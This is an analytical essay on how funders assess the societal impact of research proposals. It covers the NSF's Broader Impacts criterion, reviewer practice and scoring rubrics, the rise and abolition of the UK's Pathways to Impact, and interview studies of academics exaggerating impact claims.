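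Some of the gap may also come from how easy each promise is to check. A proposal to recruit students from a named minority makes clear what would count as success, whereas many different activities could count as a benefit to society. Watts and colleagues thought the stricter definition had not distorted their results, because researchers who intended to broaden participation almost always said so clearly. But it is also easier to tell when a clear promise has not been met, which may be part of why the criterion's vaguer categories look better.

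The reports are weak evidence of what happened. Watts and colleagues assumed that if an activity went unreported, grantees had not carried it out or had not done it well. But they also say that many of the missing activities probably took place and went unreported, because researchers did not know how much the NSF cared about them and reports did not have to cover broader impacts until 2013. Some of the documents were annual reports, which could have been written before a planned activity took place. The study could also have overcounted completed activities, because grantees wrote the reports themselves and nobody in the study checked whether the workshops took place. The 47 missing promises suggest a possible problem with one kind of commitment in one field, before the reporting rules changed.

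Even when an activity took place, the researcher might have done it without the criterion. *Quantifying and Assessing Trends on the National Science Foundation's Broader Impact Criterion* (Verdín, 2017) cites a study of 31 engineering academics who held NSF early-career awards. About 80% viewed the criterion favourably, but only half said they would continue socially relevant work at the same level if the NSF did not require it. By their own account, the requirement made a difference to about half of them. The sample is very small and includes only researchers who had recently won awards under the criterion, but the study does offer some evidence on whether the requirement changes what researchers do.

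### How much of it is boilerplate?

Critics often dismiss impact statements as boilerplate that would fit any proposal. This is different from the criticism that applicants come up with the benefits only after choosing a project. A chemist who chose a project out of curiosity might write a detailed and original account of its possible uses, and a researcher who cares deeply about flooding might write one generic sentence about benefits to society.

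The most direct support for the charge comes from people whose job includes reading proposals. Verdín interviewed four program officers in the NSF's Division of Engineering Education and Centers, who described "cookie cutter language". One complained of "pie in the sky" claims that a small project on diversity would eventually make the United States more competitive. Verdín also quotes an outside committee that reviewed the division in 2013 and found the statements often "open-ended" and indefinite. These readers had seen far more full proposals than most academics who study the criterion, so their complaint deserves some weight. But Verdín interviewed only four officers, all from one division, and irritating examples are easier to remember than adequate ones.

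Verdín coded 82 summaries of funded projects and, for several categories, ignored mentions of only one or two sentences. Under that rule, 62% of the summaries addressed broadening participation and 20% addressed US economic competitiveness. The other 80% includes both summaries that never mentioned competitiveness and summaries that mentioned it in passing. Boilerplate would probably appear in the passing mentions, so separate figures for the two groups would have been more useful for estimating how common it is.

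*Toward broader impacts* (Mardis, Hoffman and McMartin, 2012) studied abstracts from the National Science Digital Library, an NSF program, and concluded that even successful proposals often made "aspirational or incomplete claims of impact". This conclusion is about the quality of the claims, which category counts do not measure. An aspirational claim can still be specific to its project. For example, a promise that a new battery will end the use of oil is probably too ambitious, but it could not be reused in a proposal on an unrelated subject such as medieval trade.

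Nadkarni and Stasch came closest to measuring generic text by grading how specifically each abstract identified its audience. An abstract that mentioned only "the public" scored low, one that named a type of audience, such as at-risk children, scored medium, and one that named a particular partner or website scored high. Among abstracts with a broader impacts statement, 16% scored high and 58% medium, which leaves about 26% with a low score. Newer awards scored somewhat higher than older ones.

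About a quarter of these ecologists were vague in their abstracts about whom they hoped to reach. The share of boilerplate could be higher, because some promises name a specific audience but would fit many projects. One project promised to present its results at a regional conference of the Oklahoma 4-H Club, a youth organisation, and many other ecology projects in Oklahoma could have promised the same. The share could also be lower, because some of the low scorers may have named their audience in the full proposal and cut the name from the abstract to save space.

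In a larger and more recent text analysis, Perrault, a scholar at Oregon State University, used keywords to code 4,861 abstracts of projects that the NSF funded under the 2009 economic stimulus act. She found dissemination in 44.2% of them and benefits to society in only 6.7%, whereas Roberts found social benefits in 43%. Roberts had selected summaries that mentioned broader impacts and then read them. A keyword search can miss a benefit that the researcher described in other words, so each percentage should be quoted with its method.

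Perrault then read 520 abstracts that referred to the public. She found one-way communication, in which scientists inform or educate people, in 95% of them, and some form of exchange or public contribution in 13.3%. These figures give some indication of how scientists see their audience, but they don't measure how generic the sentences are. She coded "The main findings will also be disseminated to the general public", which would fit almost any proposal, as dissemination, along with a more specific promise of publications in English and Spanish.

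Graef, Foster and colleagues, in *A Framework to Characterize Broader Impact Activities* (2026), examined 105 abstracts of projects that the NSF, the NIH and the US Department of Agriculture funded at one agricultural college between 2015 and 2019. Every abstract contained a statement about impact, but the definition was broad enough to include the research itself, so this does not show that compliance has risen since Nadkarni and Stasch's 65%. Graef and colleagues ask how a reviewer can tell proposals apart when all of them include such a statement. They found activities that complemented the research, such as outreach, in 71% of the NSF abstracts and 17% of the NIH ones. The projects differed in subject as well as funder, but a gap this large suggests that researchers write what the funder asks for.

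None of these studies directly tests whether an impact statement could be used in another proposal. Researchers could test this by separating the statements from their research plans and asking readers to match them. If readers did little better than chance within a field, that would be strong evidence that the statements are boilerplate. Researchers could also measure how much wording the statements share, although two applicants can make the same empty promise in different words. Either test would need full proposals, because an abstract can make even a detailed plan look generic.

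## How reviewers judge impact and how much it counts

An NSF program officer sends each proposal to outside experts, who review it by mail, meet as a panel, or do both. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *A Study of the National Science Foundation's Criteria for Project Selection* (2001), the agency then preferred four to eight reviewers and wanted a justification for fewer than three. Reviewers comment on both criteria but give the proposal a single overall rating. If there is a panel, it discusses the proposals and tries to reach a common view. The program officer then decides what to recommend, and may overrule the reviewers.

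Accounts differ on how much impact is supposed to count. Verdín writes that the NSF requires reviewers to weigh the two criteria equally. Kimmerling, Vernon and colleagues, writing for the ASTC, describe a duty to give both "full consideration", which is weaker because a reviewer can fully consider an impact plan and still decide that it matters little. The National Science Board proposed that applicants, reviewers and staff should "equally and transparently address both criteria", which would require only equal attention, not equal weight. The NSF left this wording out of its 2026 draft guidance.

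Reviewers also have less evidence when they judge impact. They can judge the science by the methods and the applicant's earlier papers, but for impact they mostly have a promise. The Academy found that many scientists disliked speculating about impact. One of the NSF's visiting committees of outside experts split over whether applicants should have to explain to their peers why their work is relevant. Some members thought it pointless because the reviewers work in the same field and "of course they think it is societally important".

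### What reviewers did with the criterion

The Academy made its study at the request of a Senate committee. It read the files of 25 projects that the NSF funded in fiscal year 1997, under the old criteria, and 25 that it funded in fiscal year 1999. In the later files it recorded what reviewers had done with Broader Impacts:

- About 16% tried to use the criterion as intended.
- About 11% mostly repeated its wording without evaluating anything.
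- About 73% did not use it.

About a quarter of reviewers discussed the criterion, and only one in six judged a proposal by it. The Academy called this a rough assessment and warned against drawing strict quantitative conclusions from so few files. The sample also contained only successful proposals, so it would miss any reviewer who had used the criterion to get a proposal rejected.

In files from 1997, before the new rule, reviewers addressed social impact, education and opportunities for minorities almost as often as in files from 1999. The integration of research and education came up in 16 of the earlier files and 14 of the later ones, and the participation of underrepresented groups came up in 8 of the earlier files and 11 of the later ones. The Academy saw no striking difference in the kinds of projects that won grants. But the NSF had been pursuing the same goals before 1997, so the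 earlier files are an imperfect baseline.

Reviewers mentioned societal impact in some form in all 50 files, which seems inconsistent with the 73%. One reason for the difference is that a file holds several reviews, and a single comment was enough for the file to count. The Academy also found it almost impossible to separate reviewers' praise for a project's effect on society from praise for its effect on science. For example, a comment that a study of electronic excitations might "yield significant new physics in several major areas" counted as discussion of societal impact.

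The NSF had itself made a higher estimate of the share of reviews that substantively discussed Broader Impacts. Its staff read 1,123 reviews from five programs to find words that indicated such a discussion, such as "training" and "infrastructure". They then searched 16,661 electronic reviews from the first nine months of 1998 and found at least one of seven such words in 7,845. Among the reviews they had read, 82% of those with a search word did discuss the criterion, and 80% of those that discussed it contained a search word. Correcting for false matches and missed reviews gives 7,845 × 0.82 ÷ 0.80, or about 8,041 reviews, 48% of the total.

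The Academy objected that "society" might refer to a society of birds or insects, and that reviewers might use the right words without seriously considering impact. The correction for false matches largely resolves the first objection. The second is more serious, because the NSF did not state what it counted as substantive. About half of reviews in the late 1990s dealt with Broader Impacts by the most generous standard, but only about a sixth of reviewers did so by a strict one.

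The Academy also interviewed ten reviewers by telephone, from a list that the NSF supplied. The agency had preferred this to a widely distributed questionnaire. About half of the ten found the Broader Impacts criterion vague, and about a third opposed its goals, including some who refused to apply it. Those who applied both criteria usually eliminated proposals on Intellectual Merit first and used Broader Impacts only to choose among the rest. Ten people are too few for these proportions to mean much, but the NSF staff and outside experts whom the Academy interviewed described the same practice, except that reviewers of education projects might start with Broader Impacts.

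The NSF responded by changing the forms. Its merit review report for fiscal year 2000 announced a separate on-screen page for each criterion, which made it harder to overlook one. Complaints continued. *What scientists and engineers are saying* quotes a visiting committee that in 2005 still found applicants, reviewers, panels and program directors inconsistent in addressing Broader Impacts. Another committee asked for more clarity about the criterion "but not more emphasis". A later NSF presentation, which used data from the agency's 2016 merit review report, again noted that many reviews failed to address the criterion fully. Consistent with this, Watts and colleagues found that panel summaries left out many of the activities in the proposals. None of these sources gives a rate comparable to the Academy's 73%, so it is unclear how much the new forms helped.

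### What NSF staff report

Some of the neglect probably comes from confusion. Verdín cites a survey of more than 4,516 people for the Board's review of the criteria in 2010–11. Only 32% of NSF officials and 19% of advisory committee members thought that reviewers had a high or very high understanding of Broader Impacts. Even fewer thought that applicants did (22% and 15%). But people who took part in that review also tended to agree that Intellectual Merit *should* count for more, and better guidance would not change the mind of a reviewer who holds that view.

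The staff survey in the Board's 2025 report found much the same pattern. The Board's commission used this survey and, according to FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026), also held focus groups and listening sessions and asked the public for information.

| Question to NSF staff | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which criterion gets more weight? | Intellectual Merit | 61% |
| | Both equally | 34% |
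| | Broader Impacts | 5% |
| Is it clear how to assess the criterion? | Intellectual Merit: yes | 96% |
| | Broader Impacts: yes | 53% |

The table paraphrases the survey questions because the National Science Board's summary of the results omits the original wording. The February 2026 National Science Board presentation gives sample sizes of 204 and 232 but does not match them to the two questions. If the respondents were a random sample, the 61% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Neither document gives a response rate, which is a bigger worry than the margin of error.

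The survey covered staff, whereas the Academy had looked at reviewers. Staff views matter because program officers make the funding recommendations and could make up for reviewers who don't care about impact. The 61% suggests that most don't try to. The four program officers whom Verdín interviewed said that reviewers, too, favour Intellectual Merit even when told to weigh the criteria equally.

But "more weight" could describe a program officer who splits the weight 55 to 45 or one who barely reads the impact section. Even the 34% who report equal weights may give impact much less influence than they think.

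### Nominal and effective weight

A criterion's nominal weight is the share that the rules or the reviewers assign to it. Its effective weight is how much it contributes to the differences between final scores, which determine who wins. If every proposal gets four out of five for impact, then impact can make up half of the total score without changing the ranking.

Suppose a funder adds a merit score M and an impact score I, with weights w<sub>M</sub> and w<sub>I</sub>. Let σ<sub>M</sub> and σ<sub>I</sub> be their standard deviations, which measure how widely each score varies between proposals. If the two scores are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of the two weighted variances, and impact's share of it is:

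w<sub>I</sub>²σ<sub>I</sub>² / (w<sub>M</sub>²σ<sub>M</sub>² + w<sub>I</sub>²σ<sub>I</sub>²)

If a funder weights merit and impact equally, and the scores have a spread of 1.0 for merit and 0.3 for impact, impact accounts for 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%, of the variance in the total score. To give impact the same influence as merit, the funder would have to give it 3.3 times the weight, or about 77% of the total. The two spreads are made up for illustration, and NSF panels do not add scores.

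There is some reason to expect impact scores to vary little in practice. Nearly half of NSF staff did not find it clear how to judge an impact plan, and a reviewer who doesn't know how may give a middling score to be safe. When applicants make much the same promises, reviewers also have little reason to score them differently. If scores do vary little, an instruction to weigh the criteria equally would have little effect. The funder would first need proposals that differ in their likely impact and reviewers who can see the difference.

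The assumption that science and impact scores are independent may also be wrong. A reviewer who admires the science may mark the impact plan generously too. When the scores are correlated in this way, impact has no clear share of the variance, and much of the impact score reflects the reviewer's opinion of the science.

Impact counts for more when reviewers use Intellectual Merit as a cut-off, because the remaining proposals differ less in merit. If the spread of merit among them falls from 1.0 to 0.3, impact accounts for half of the variance under the same formula. So an impact plan could be irrelevant to most applicants and still matter a lot to those near the funding line. How many it affects depends on how strict the cut-off is. With 100 proposals and money for 20, reviewers would use impact to eliminate five proposals if 25 pass the cut-off, or 40 if 60 pass.

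Nobody can calculate from a single overall rating how much impact actually counts at the NSF. This is a good argument for the separate scores that Kimmerling and colleagues want, even if the agency never adds them up. The European Union already scores impact separately.

### What Irish reviewers looked for

Science Foundation Ireland, a public funder of science and engineering, gave its reviewers a separate section for comments on impact. In *How to evaluate ex ante impact?*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2020) analysed those comments for a large grant scheme, the Investigators Programme. The call for proposals defined impact broadly, including health, quality of life, creative output and links with business. But Ma and colleagues found that reviewers favoured short-term, tangible impacts, especially commercial ones.

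Reviewers were also more concrete and detailed about the process of achieving impact than about its eventual outcomes. Social Science Space's *Think of impact statements as maps not short stories* (2020), which gives the researchers' own account of the 2016 round, treats this as a sign that reviewers preferred short-term impacts. That doesn't quite follow, because a reviewer can say more about whether a company has agreed to test a device than about a claim that the device may improve health in twenty years, and may still think the health claim is more important.

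Whatever the reason, an applicant who read such reviews would learn to promise commercial benefits soon. This might make statements easier to check, but it would also favour projects already near the market, which may need public money least.

*A review of funder instructions and grant reviewer practices*, a literature review meant to inform an evaluation of how the NSF applies Broader Impacts, found instead that funders and reviewers seem to focus on the outcomes of broader impacts and pay less attention to the methods for achieving them. Perhaps Irish reviewers were unusual, or perhaps reviewers base their ratings on outcomes but comment mostly on methods. An analysis of comments alone can't distinguish these possibilities or show how far two reviewers would agree about the same proposal. On grant proposals in general, the literature review found that reviewers often disagree about merit,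 though they seem to become more consistent with experience.

Scientists may be the wrong people to judge impact. The National Science Board wants more reviewers from industry, and its April 2026 presentation reports that only just over half of NSF staff thought reviewers represented a wide enough range of people and institutions. SFI had already tried mixed panels. According to Luo's account on an LSE blog, in 2014 and 2015 a panel of academics judged the science, and a separate panel of academics and non-academics judged the impact. In 2016 a single panel of academics judged both.

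Luo, Ma and Shankar (2021), in *Does the Inclusion of Non-academic Reviewers Make any Difference*, compared 164 review reports from the two arrangements. The comparison is useful for studying how panels talk about impact, but it is a weak test of what non-academics contribute, because SFI removed them and ended the separate discussion of impact at the same time. A panel that has just discussed the science at length might neglect impact whoever sits on it. A better test would send the same proposals to impact panels with and without non-academics.

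### Tests of a rubric

Another remedy is to tell reviewers in more detail what to look for. The Center for Advancing Research Impact in Society (ARIS) developed a scoring rubric for Broader Impacts plans. It splits the NSF's five review questions into narrower criteria, such as whether the plan identifies its audience, has a realistic timeline and includes a way to evaluate success. *The Reliability and Validity of the ARIS Broader Impacts Rubric*, by Iverson, O'Connell and colleagues, describes tests of it between 2020 and 2024. Two of the researchers had helped develop the rubric.

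In the last round, 20 researchers rated four plans on 16 criteria. Iverson and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when ratings depend mostly on the plan and 0 when they depend mostly on the rater. They considered values above 0.5 at least moderate. The timeline criterion reached 0.97 and the evaluation criterion 0.92. The only criterion below 0.5 in their table was whether the plan suited its audience, at 0.42.

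However, these figures describe the average mark of all 20 raters, and an NSF proposal might have three or four reviewers. Averaging over many people cancels out much of their disagreement. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater. Solving for r using the published figures, then applying the formula with a smaller k, gives a rough estimate of how reliable a smaller group's average would be.

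| Criterion | 20 raters (published) | 3 raters (calculated) | 1 rater (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Evaluation | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Target audience characteristics | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Target audience alignment | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With three reviewers, the rubric's marks would still be fairly consistent for a timeline, but hardly consistent at all for whether the plan suited the people it was meant for. These numbers are uncertain because they rest on only four plans. If those plans varied more in quality than real proposals do, reviewers would agree less in practice than these numbers suggest.

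The criteria with the most agreement mostly concern features a reader can find on the page, such as a timeline, a suitable team and a partner with a defined role. But judging whether a plan suits its audience requires knowing that audience. One researcher admitted to rating plans highly when they seemed right for a familiar audience, even if the applicant hadn't explained why, and to marking down plans that "just smelled funny" when the audience was unfamiliar.

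The researchers mostly liked the rubric. One said of past NSF panels that "no one really knew what was supposed to be in a broader impact statement". A shared rubric would fix that, and applicants could use it too. But the researchers did not know how to combine 16 marks into one score. Iverson and colleagues also warn against using the rubric to set a pass mark, because they did not test it for that.

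Iverson and colleagues tested what they call content validity by asking experts and researchers whether each criterion was relevant to judging a plan. Enough of them agreed that 12 of the 16 criteria were relevant. They split evenly on whether a plan should have to be "evidence-based", partly because they could not agree on how this differed from "research-based". Asking experts about relevance is a sensible first check, but it is much weaker than testing predictive validity. The study did not compare the four plans' scores with what the plans later achieved, so a plan with a high score may be well organised without being any more likely to benefit anyone.

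## The UK's Pathways to Impact, 2009 to 2020

In 2009 the UK research councils, public agencies that each fund a group of disciplines, introduced Pathways to Impact. Applicants had to say who might benefit from their research and what the research team would do to make that more likely, but they did not have to show that a benefit would occur.

### The two documents

The University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact* describes the two documents that applicants had to supply. Applicants used the Impact Summary (up to 4,000 characters) to say who outside academia would benefit and how, and the Pathways to Impact plan (up to two pages) to explain how they would work with those people. Benefits to other researchers went in a separate section of the application. A promise to publish in journals, which could help satisfy the NSF, therefore did not belong in the plan unless the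 applicant could explain how it would lead to a benefit outside science.

*Writing a decent Pathways to impact statement* (2020), a blogger's guide for applicants, uses the example of an invented study of whether chronic gum disease raises the risk of dementia. The summary might list people at risk, health services, drug companies and social care providers, and the plan would say how the team would reach each group. The guide contrasts a vague promise to attend conferences with a promise to submit an abstract to a named Alzheimer's conference in a given year. It also recommends a timetable, a budget and a way to measure success. For an information video, it suggests counting downloads or views, though these counts would not show whether viewers took better care of their gums.

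In *Pathways to Impact* (2016), Research Councils UK (RCUK), then the councils' umbrella body, advised applicants to draft the impact summary very early so that it could inform the design of the research. It also told them to make the impact plan "project-specific and not generalised" and to budget for activities such as workshops.

A few applicants could use the plan to explain why they had no route to impact. The blogger's guide advised pure mathematicians in this position to propose some public engagement anyway and to name fields, such as cryptography, where their work might eventually be useful. A mathematician who followed this advice would have written much the same text as one applying to the NSF.

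### What a weak plan could cost

RCUK called research excellence its primary criterion. After a review of the requirement, RCUK (2015) announced that a "clearly thought through and acceptable" plan would be a condition of funding at panels held after April 1, 2015. No grant from those panels could start until the applicant had supplied one. RCUK described the change as harmonising the councils' approach.

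The UK councils could choose a project for its science and then send the plan back, whereas the NSF checked for the required text before review. Emerald's *Celebrating Pathways to Impact* (2018) warned applicants that they would have to rewrite a failed plan until the funder was satisfied, and that they could not add costs at that stage. A weak plan could therefore delay a grant and commit the researcher to new work without extra funding.

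It is less clear how often a weak plan led to a proposal's rejection. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) treated impact as a separate assessment criterion until 2020. The blogger's guide warned that reviewers might take a poor plan as a sign of a poor proposal, and that the plan could decide between closely ranked applications. University of Oxford guidance from September 2019 also told researchers that a well-written plan could make the difference between funding and rejection.

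However, both guides were meant to make applicants take the plan seriously. The blogger also admitted seeing funded proposals with rather weak plans. According to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which took over the councils in 2018, said the two documents had been of little benefit in funding decisions. This is a second-hand account of what UKRI said when it was dropping the requirement, but UKRI was better placed than any applicant to know.

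The low standard may be part of the explanation. Holliman (2015), in *Towards an open research university*, complained that the councils funded only excellent research but settled for an "acceptable" plan, and called for a consistent framework for reviewers. If nearly every plan is acceptable, or becomes so after a rewrite, plans have almost no effect on the choice between proposals. They could still be useful if they led researchers to do more to get their results used.

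### What became of the plans

RCUK's 2015 review was a consultation with academics and users of research. A later review by the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds astronomy, particle physics and nuclear physics, looked more closely at practice, following plans for public engagement through planning, assessment, monitoring and reporting. *Pathways to excellence in public engagement* (Holliman, 2018) summarises the results. Holliman chaired the working group, which used evidence from researchers and from the outputs they had reported to STFC.

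The group found problems at every stage. Researchers were unsure whether they needed a good plan to get funded, and panels assessed plans inconsistently. Applicants rarely asked for money for the activities they proposed. The group found little evidence that anyone actively managed the plans once a project was under way. Researchers were recording more activities than before but did not consistently measure their effects.

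Holliman's summary omits how many plans STFC funded and how many researchers carried them out, so it can't show how often researchers kept their promises. Holliman had been campaigning for more ambitious engagement and may have held the plans to a higher standard than most physicists would.

Holliman's most useful finding is that applicants left engagement out of their budgets because panels gave priority to what they saw as genuine research. An applicant who expected a panel to begrudge £5,000 for workshops could promise the workshops without requesting the money. The plan would look just as good to a reviewer who did not check the budget, but the researcher would have less reason to carry it out. Emerald told applicants not to worry about commitments they might not keep, because the exercise was about potential, "not delivering on promises".

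The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* reports that about 15% of researchers in its mathematical, physical and life sciences departments requested money for public engagement through Pathways. The post presents this as evidence of demand, which is reasonable, but about 85% did not request any.

In the second post, a staff member at the University of Oxford gave early findings from more than 100 plans that researchers had submitted to a few funders in 2019. Almost all the plans promised public engagement, nearly always to inform and inspire. Many researchers proposed digital resources or visits to schools and festivals, which cost money, but they rarely requested funds for them. They also rarely connected the activities to the audience and the research. The post includes no percentages and no explanation of how the plans were chosen. Still, its findings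 come from the plans themselves and match what Holliman found at STFC. The preference for one-way communication also resembles Perrault's findings on NSF abstracts.

Fast Track Impact's *10 lessons from grant proposals that led to the most significant* (2016) is less informative. This training company collected plans from researchers whose impact case studies had received top marks in the 2014 REF, and looked for common elements. It did not compare them with plans behind low-scoring case studies, which may have had the same elements.

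### The abolition and the reasons for it

UKRI's executive committee decided in December 2019 to drop both documents. The news leaked in late January 2020, and UKRI confirmed that the requirement would end on March 1. McKen (2020) wrote in *Future of Impact in UKRI applications* that the decision surprised universities.

*Pathways to Impact* (2020), a notice giving UKRI's and EPSRC's reasons for removing the separate impact section, presents the change as a way to reduce bureaucracy for applicants and simplify the application system. UKRI also claimed that Pathways had helped to change research culture, so a separate section was no longer necessary. Applicants would instead discuss impact in the case for support, the main description of the project. EPSRC added that a "one size fits all" document had not suited every discipline.

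Commentators were harsher. Staff at the Institute of Development Studies wrote that many researchers had seen the plans as a tick-box exercise. They also thought the plans sustained a myth that impact comes from single projects, when it usually comes from a body of research and takes years. Fenby-Hulse, impact manager at Teesside University, called the plans "a blunt tool" and doubted that they had produced significant benefits that would not have happened anyway. He also mentioned pressure from the prime minister's office for a less bureaucratic system. In its notice, by contrast, UKRI said the plans had succeeded and were therefore no longer needed.

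A 2017 survey cited by Fenby-Hulse is some evidence against that claim. Vitae, a research careers organisation, found that 35% of early-career researchers had never heard of Pathways to Impact and another 35% had heard of it but did not know what it was. Many of them had probably never led a grant application, so the survey is weak evidence of what experienced applicants knew. But such low awareness, eight years after the requirement began, is hard to reconcile with a change of culture across the whole profession.

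Many researchers were relieved. Research Professional News' *What are the implications of UKRI's altered impact strategy?* describes colleagues on Twitter who had "jumped ecstatically to acceptance". Even the IDS staff who helped researchers achieve impact expected that no academics would mourn the plans.

They nevertheless worried about what would be lost with the statements. IDS staff had to connect more than 200 projects with policy-makers and practitioners, and even a thin plan gave them somewhere to start. At Oxford, the requirement had led researchers to ask for help during each application. Without it, support staff would have to persuade them that engagement was worth discussing. Fenby-Hulse feared that researchers would neglect impact once it became optional, because it takes time and often does little for their careers.

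The fear that engagement would lose its funding was only partly justified, since UKRI still let applicants request money for it. But Laegran noted in *UKRI*, a post for researchers at the University of Edinburgh, that UKRI would not lengthen the case for support. An applicant who wanted to describe a programme of workshops now had to take space from the science. Universities still had a financial reason to employ impact staff, because the weight of impact in the REF rose to 25% in 2021.

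### What UKRI asks now

The councils interpreted the new approach differently. Later in 2020, the Oxford staff member who had read the plans compared five councils' standard guidance.

| Council | What applicants had to do | What reviewers had to assess |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC | Describe who may benefit and the wider economic and social context | The approach to achieving impact, as part of research quality |
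| Biotechnology and Biological Sciences (BBSRC) | Describe possible routes to impact, but not as a separate work package | Economic and social impact, including any plans for achieving it |
| Natural Environment (NERC) | Explain how they will enable economic and social impact | Scientific impact, and any impact a partner could add |
| STFC | Use separate schemes for public engagement | Economic impact only |
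| Medical Research Council (MRC) | Say how results will reach users in the health services | Social and economic impact, under scientific potential, for most grants |

NERC applicants could write about social benefits, but reviewers were not explicitly told to consider them. MRC reviewers still had to consider impact, although applicants no longer submitted a separate document on it.

EPSRC went furthest in removing prediction from the review. In its guidance for EPSRC's standard calls, UKRI tells reviewers that applicants need not predict the value or reach of their impact. It also tells reviewers not to weigh the relative importance of the impacts that applicants identify, or try to assess the direct return on investment. This should protect long-term research from the preference for quick commercial results that Ma and colleagues found among Irish reviewers. It also means that reviewers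 should give a project no extra credit for a larger potential benefit. But reviewers separately judge a proposal's national importance, including its contribution to major social challenges, so a project's topic can still count in its favour.

In its own guidance, STFC (2021) likewise accepted that nobody can foresee every impact, but argued that planning helps researchers notice opportunities when they arise.

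According to Research Professional News (2022), UKRI opened a consultation on January 10, 2022 about the role of impact in grant applications, to improve its funding processes and prepare a new reference guide. The separate Pathways to Impact plan has not returned. In *What to include in your application*, its guidance for NERC applicants as of August 2025, UKRI says they should consider how they might achieve impact throughout the project, depending on the requirements of the funding opportunity. They may include relevant costs if they justify them. In *Impact in Funding Applications*, the University of Essex tells its researchers that they must still consider who could benefit and what they will do to make this happen. The Impact Summary and the plan used to cover nearly the same questions.

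### How to measure the effect of the change

The Oxford staff member intended to compare the 2019 plans with applications written after the abolition. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so it is unclear whether engagement fell, improved or stayed the same.

A good test of whether dropping Pathways to Impact changed what researchers did would compare full applications to the same schemes before and after March 2020. It would record how many budgeted for engagement, how much they budgeted, and how many named a partner outside academia. It would then follow the funded projects to see which activities took place, preferably by asking the partners as well as the researchers. Counting words about impact would be a poor test, because applicants lost two pages and 4,000 characters of dedicated space and so probably wrote less about impact even if they planned to do just as much.

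If 15% of applications included an engagement budget before the change, as the first Oxford post might suggest, the study would need about 680 applications from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. With 100 from each period, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 4%.

The pandemic is a bigger problem because it closed schools and cancelled festivals within weeks of the abolition, so engagement would have fallen in 2020 under any rules. Researchers could partly address this by comparing the change at NERC, where reviewers had little explicit instruction to consider social impact, with the change at the MRC, where they still had to. If engagement budgets became 6 percentage points less common at NERC and 2 points less common at the MRC, the 4-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of the weaker instruction. The pandemic may have affected medical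 and environmental researchers differently, so the study should also check whether the two councils had followed similar trends before 2020.

Even a good study that found little change after abolition might not show why. That result would fit both UKRI's claim that researchers had absorbed the habit of planning for impact and the critics' claim that the plans were empty. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how much engagement took place before 2020 and whether it had grown since 2009. A large fall in engagement after abolition would be easier to interpret, because it would count against both claims and support those who feared that researchers would neglect impact without the rule.

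## Exaggeration in impact statements

Jennifer Chubb began interviewing British academics in 2011, about two years after they started writing Pathways to Impact plans. Several told her that writing one meant exaggerating, or even lying. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) draws on interviews with 50 academics in the UK and Australia and argues that competition for grants was producing "impact sensationalism". Chubb's doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* (2017), gives a fuller account based on 51 interviews.

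### What academics admitted

Chubb interviewed 30 people at one research-intensive university in the UK and 21 at another in Australia. She did most of the UK interviews in 2011, added a group of women scientists there in 2015, and did the Australian interviews in 2013. In the UK, she worked mainly from a list of more than 500 successful and unsuccessful grant applications, choosing people to cover a range of disciplines and include enough women. She also invited five researchers whose awards for promoting the impact of their work required them to take part. In Australia, the university's research office suggested people and checked that they were interested. Of the 51 academics, 42 had experience of impact statements in grant applications and 32 had reviewed them.

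"If I want to do basic science, I have to tell you lies," said a chemistry professor in the UK. Another remark from UK chemistry was about an embellished claim: "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." An Australian philosopher thought it virtually impossible to write a grant application without lying. An Australian professor of languages described adding a part to his project that might attract funding, although he didn't believe in the connection it relied on. A British lecturer who reviewed applications said that people either ignored the question of impact or wrote something she didn't believe.

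The interviewees had several excuses:

- *Survival.* An Australian law professor said that anyone too ethical to bend the rules would be in trouble with their head of department.
- *A foolish question.* Many thought that nobody could predict impact, so the fault lay with the funders who asked. An Australian finance professor wondered if he was supposed to write that he was Columbus and would discover the West Indies.
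- *Separation.* Some regarded the impact statement as separate from the research, so embellishing it left their integrity as scholars intact.
- *Storytelling.* An Australian soil scientist said that researchers in pure mathematics or the arts could tell a good story about how their work fitted into a bigger picture, which took imagination but was not lying.
- *Expert readers.* An Australian education professor expected academic reviewers to see through the embellishments anyway.

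It isn't clear that honest impact statements lose people grants, which weakens the excuse that applicants exaggerate to survive. In Chubb and Watermeyer's *Impact sensationalism*, a blog post about the study, some interviewees said that impact did not decide how they assessed applications, while others said it did. UK applicants could also use the plan to explain why their work had no route to impact. Still, an applicant who doesn't know how much the statement counts has little to lose by exaggerating.

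### How common is it?

Chubb reports the admissions with words such as "many" and "several" rather than counts, and she often groups people who exaggerated with people who thought their colleagues did. She wanted a rich set of views and did not claim that the sample was representative. Even if she had picked 51 people at random from all applicants and half had admitted to exaggerating, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 36% to 64%. Her sample came from two research-intensive universities, so it is a much weaker basis for an estimate than a random sample would be.

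The interviews could be biased in either direction. Most of the people Chubb approached in the UK agreed to talk, which makes it less likely that she heard only from the angriest, and the five award holders may have been unusually friendly to impact requirements. But she expected some people to use the interview to vent, and she acknowledges that their accounts may themselves be embellished.

The interviews are good evidence that some experienced researchers in both countries knowingly exaggerated and thought it normal. *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, an article by Chubb and Watermeyer in The Conversation, reports that this was particularly so in fields such as theoretical physics and literary theory, where uses are hard to see. But the interviews don't show whether one statement in ten is inflated or most of them are.

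Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said in response to the study that a few proposals had gone too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could tell plausible claims from fictitious ones. He had seen far more applications than Chubb, but he was defending his own agency's process and could know only about exaggerations that someone had noticed.

An anonymous survey could measure exaggeration better if no answer revealed whether that respondent had exaggerated. In randomized response, each person is asked whether they have exaggerated and privately tosses a coin, answering "yes" on heads and truthfully on tails. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully. So about 30% have exaggerated, but nobody can tell which ones.

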